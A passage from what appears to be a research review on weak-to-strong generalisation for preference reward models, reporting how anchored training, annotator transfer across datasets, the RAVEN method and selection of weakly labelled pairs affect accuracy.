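Early stopping used only held-out pairs from HelpSteer3, yet it also improved accuracy on the other two datasets. Part of the poor transfer was therefore ordinary overfitting. But the Qwen student did worse on all three datasets with early stopping, so it doesn't reliably help.

The best value of $\lambda$ was $10^{-4}$, the smallest the researchers tried, so a weaker penalty might work better. Anchoring made training take about 14% longer.

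The gains did not carry over for the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The annotator and the student trained with the ordinary loss both scored 59.4%, while the anchored student scored 56.8%. Changing the penalty strength or the layer didn't help. A student trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.4%, also below the annotator, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. HelpSteer3's preferences may be a poor guide to Anthropic Helpful's. SEAM, which did badly on most datasets, scored 67.6% here.

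In a small test of practical use, the Llama reward models tried to pick the best of four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. Those trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring chose the top-rated answer 48.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for those trained with the ordinary loss and 25% for guessing. No one trained a policy with these reward models, so their effect on a model's writing is unknown.

### When the annotator labels unfamiliar pairs

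The dataset can also change earlier, when an annotator trained on one dataset labels pairs from another. Afzali and colleagues point out that a trainer can reuse a small annotator to label new pairs, which would make weak labels even cheaper. But their annotators and students learned from separate parts of the same dataset.

An annotator trained on one preference dataset could perform badly on a different kind of data. The Llama annotator trained on HelpSteer3 matched 74.0% of the labels in that dataset but only 53.0% of those in Anthropic Helpful. If the mismatches were random errors, 10,000 of its labels would be as useful as about 2,300 clean pairs on HelpSteer3, but only about 35 on Anthropic Helpful.

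Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested this kind of change directly. Half-billion-parameter Qwen annotators learned from helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, then labelled harmlessness comparisons for a 7-billion-parameter student. In a second experiment, the annotators learned from comparisons of summaries and labelled pairs where the better answer sounds more human. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the student's pairs, so these experiments test the annotator's ability to transfer and not the student's. GPT-4o judged the students' own answers, and the table gives win rates in per cent:

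| Annotators' training → student's pairs | Annotator | Student, one annotator | Student, three averaged | RAVEN | Student, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness → harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Summaries → human-like answers | 57.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 83.0 |
| Harmlessness → harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 67.0 |

RAVEN, the paper's method, combines three annotators that differ only in their random starting points. The student first trains on pairs where all three agree, then on every pair while also learning how much weight to give each annotator. In the image experiments, the largest weight usually went to the most accurate annotator, although the student trained without ground-truth labels.

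According to the paper, a change of data can leave the student worse than its annotator. This happened for 11 of 19 kinds of image distortion, but not with preferences. A student with a single annotator did almost equally well whether that annotator had learned from helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons (61.4% and 61.5%). However, the student in the helpfulness experiment had three times as many training pairs, which may have hidden some of the harm.

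### Does selecting pairs help on another dataset?

None of these preference experiments compares a selected subset of weak labels with a random subset of the same size and tests both on other datasets. Jeon and colleagues ran a similar test on images. Training only on images that all three annotators labelled the same way gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, compared with 49.8% for training on all images. Accuracy rose on two datasets and fell on the third. They didn't repeat this test with preference pairs.

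Wen and colleagues selected weakly labelled preference pairs from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 to train their students, and took some of the test pairs from two other collections, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. One method devised by AI agents kept half of the training pairs, favouring those whose weak label fitted patterns in the student's own representations and on which the annotator was moderately confident. It recovered 75% of the performance gap, whereas people had recovered 23%.

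This is the most direct evidence that selection can work beyond one dataset, but the published score combines familiar and unfamiliar test pairs, so the gain could come mostly from the familiar ones. The agents also had unlimited submissions, so they may have tuned the method to the test pairs. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trained reward models on a selected 10% of several datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a separate collection. It used the datasets' own labels, so it doesn't show how well selection works with a weak annotator's labels.

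A filter could plausibly help on the original dataset but hurt on others. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues that a reward model generalises well only if it learns large score differences and its training pairs cover the comparisons it will face. In experiments with four datasets, coverage helped explain variation in accuracy that score differences alone didn't. If the annotator is confident about only some kinds of pair, a filter could remove both wrong labels and comparisons that would help the student on another dataset.
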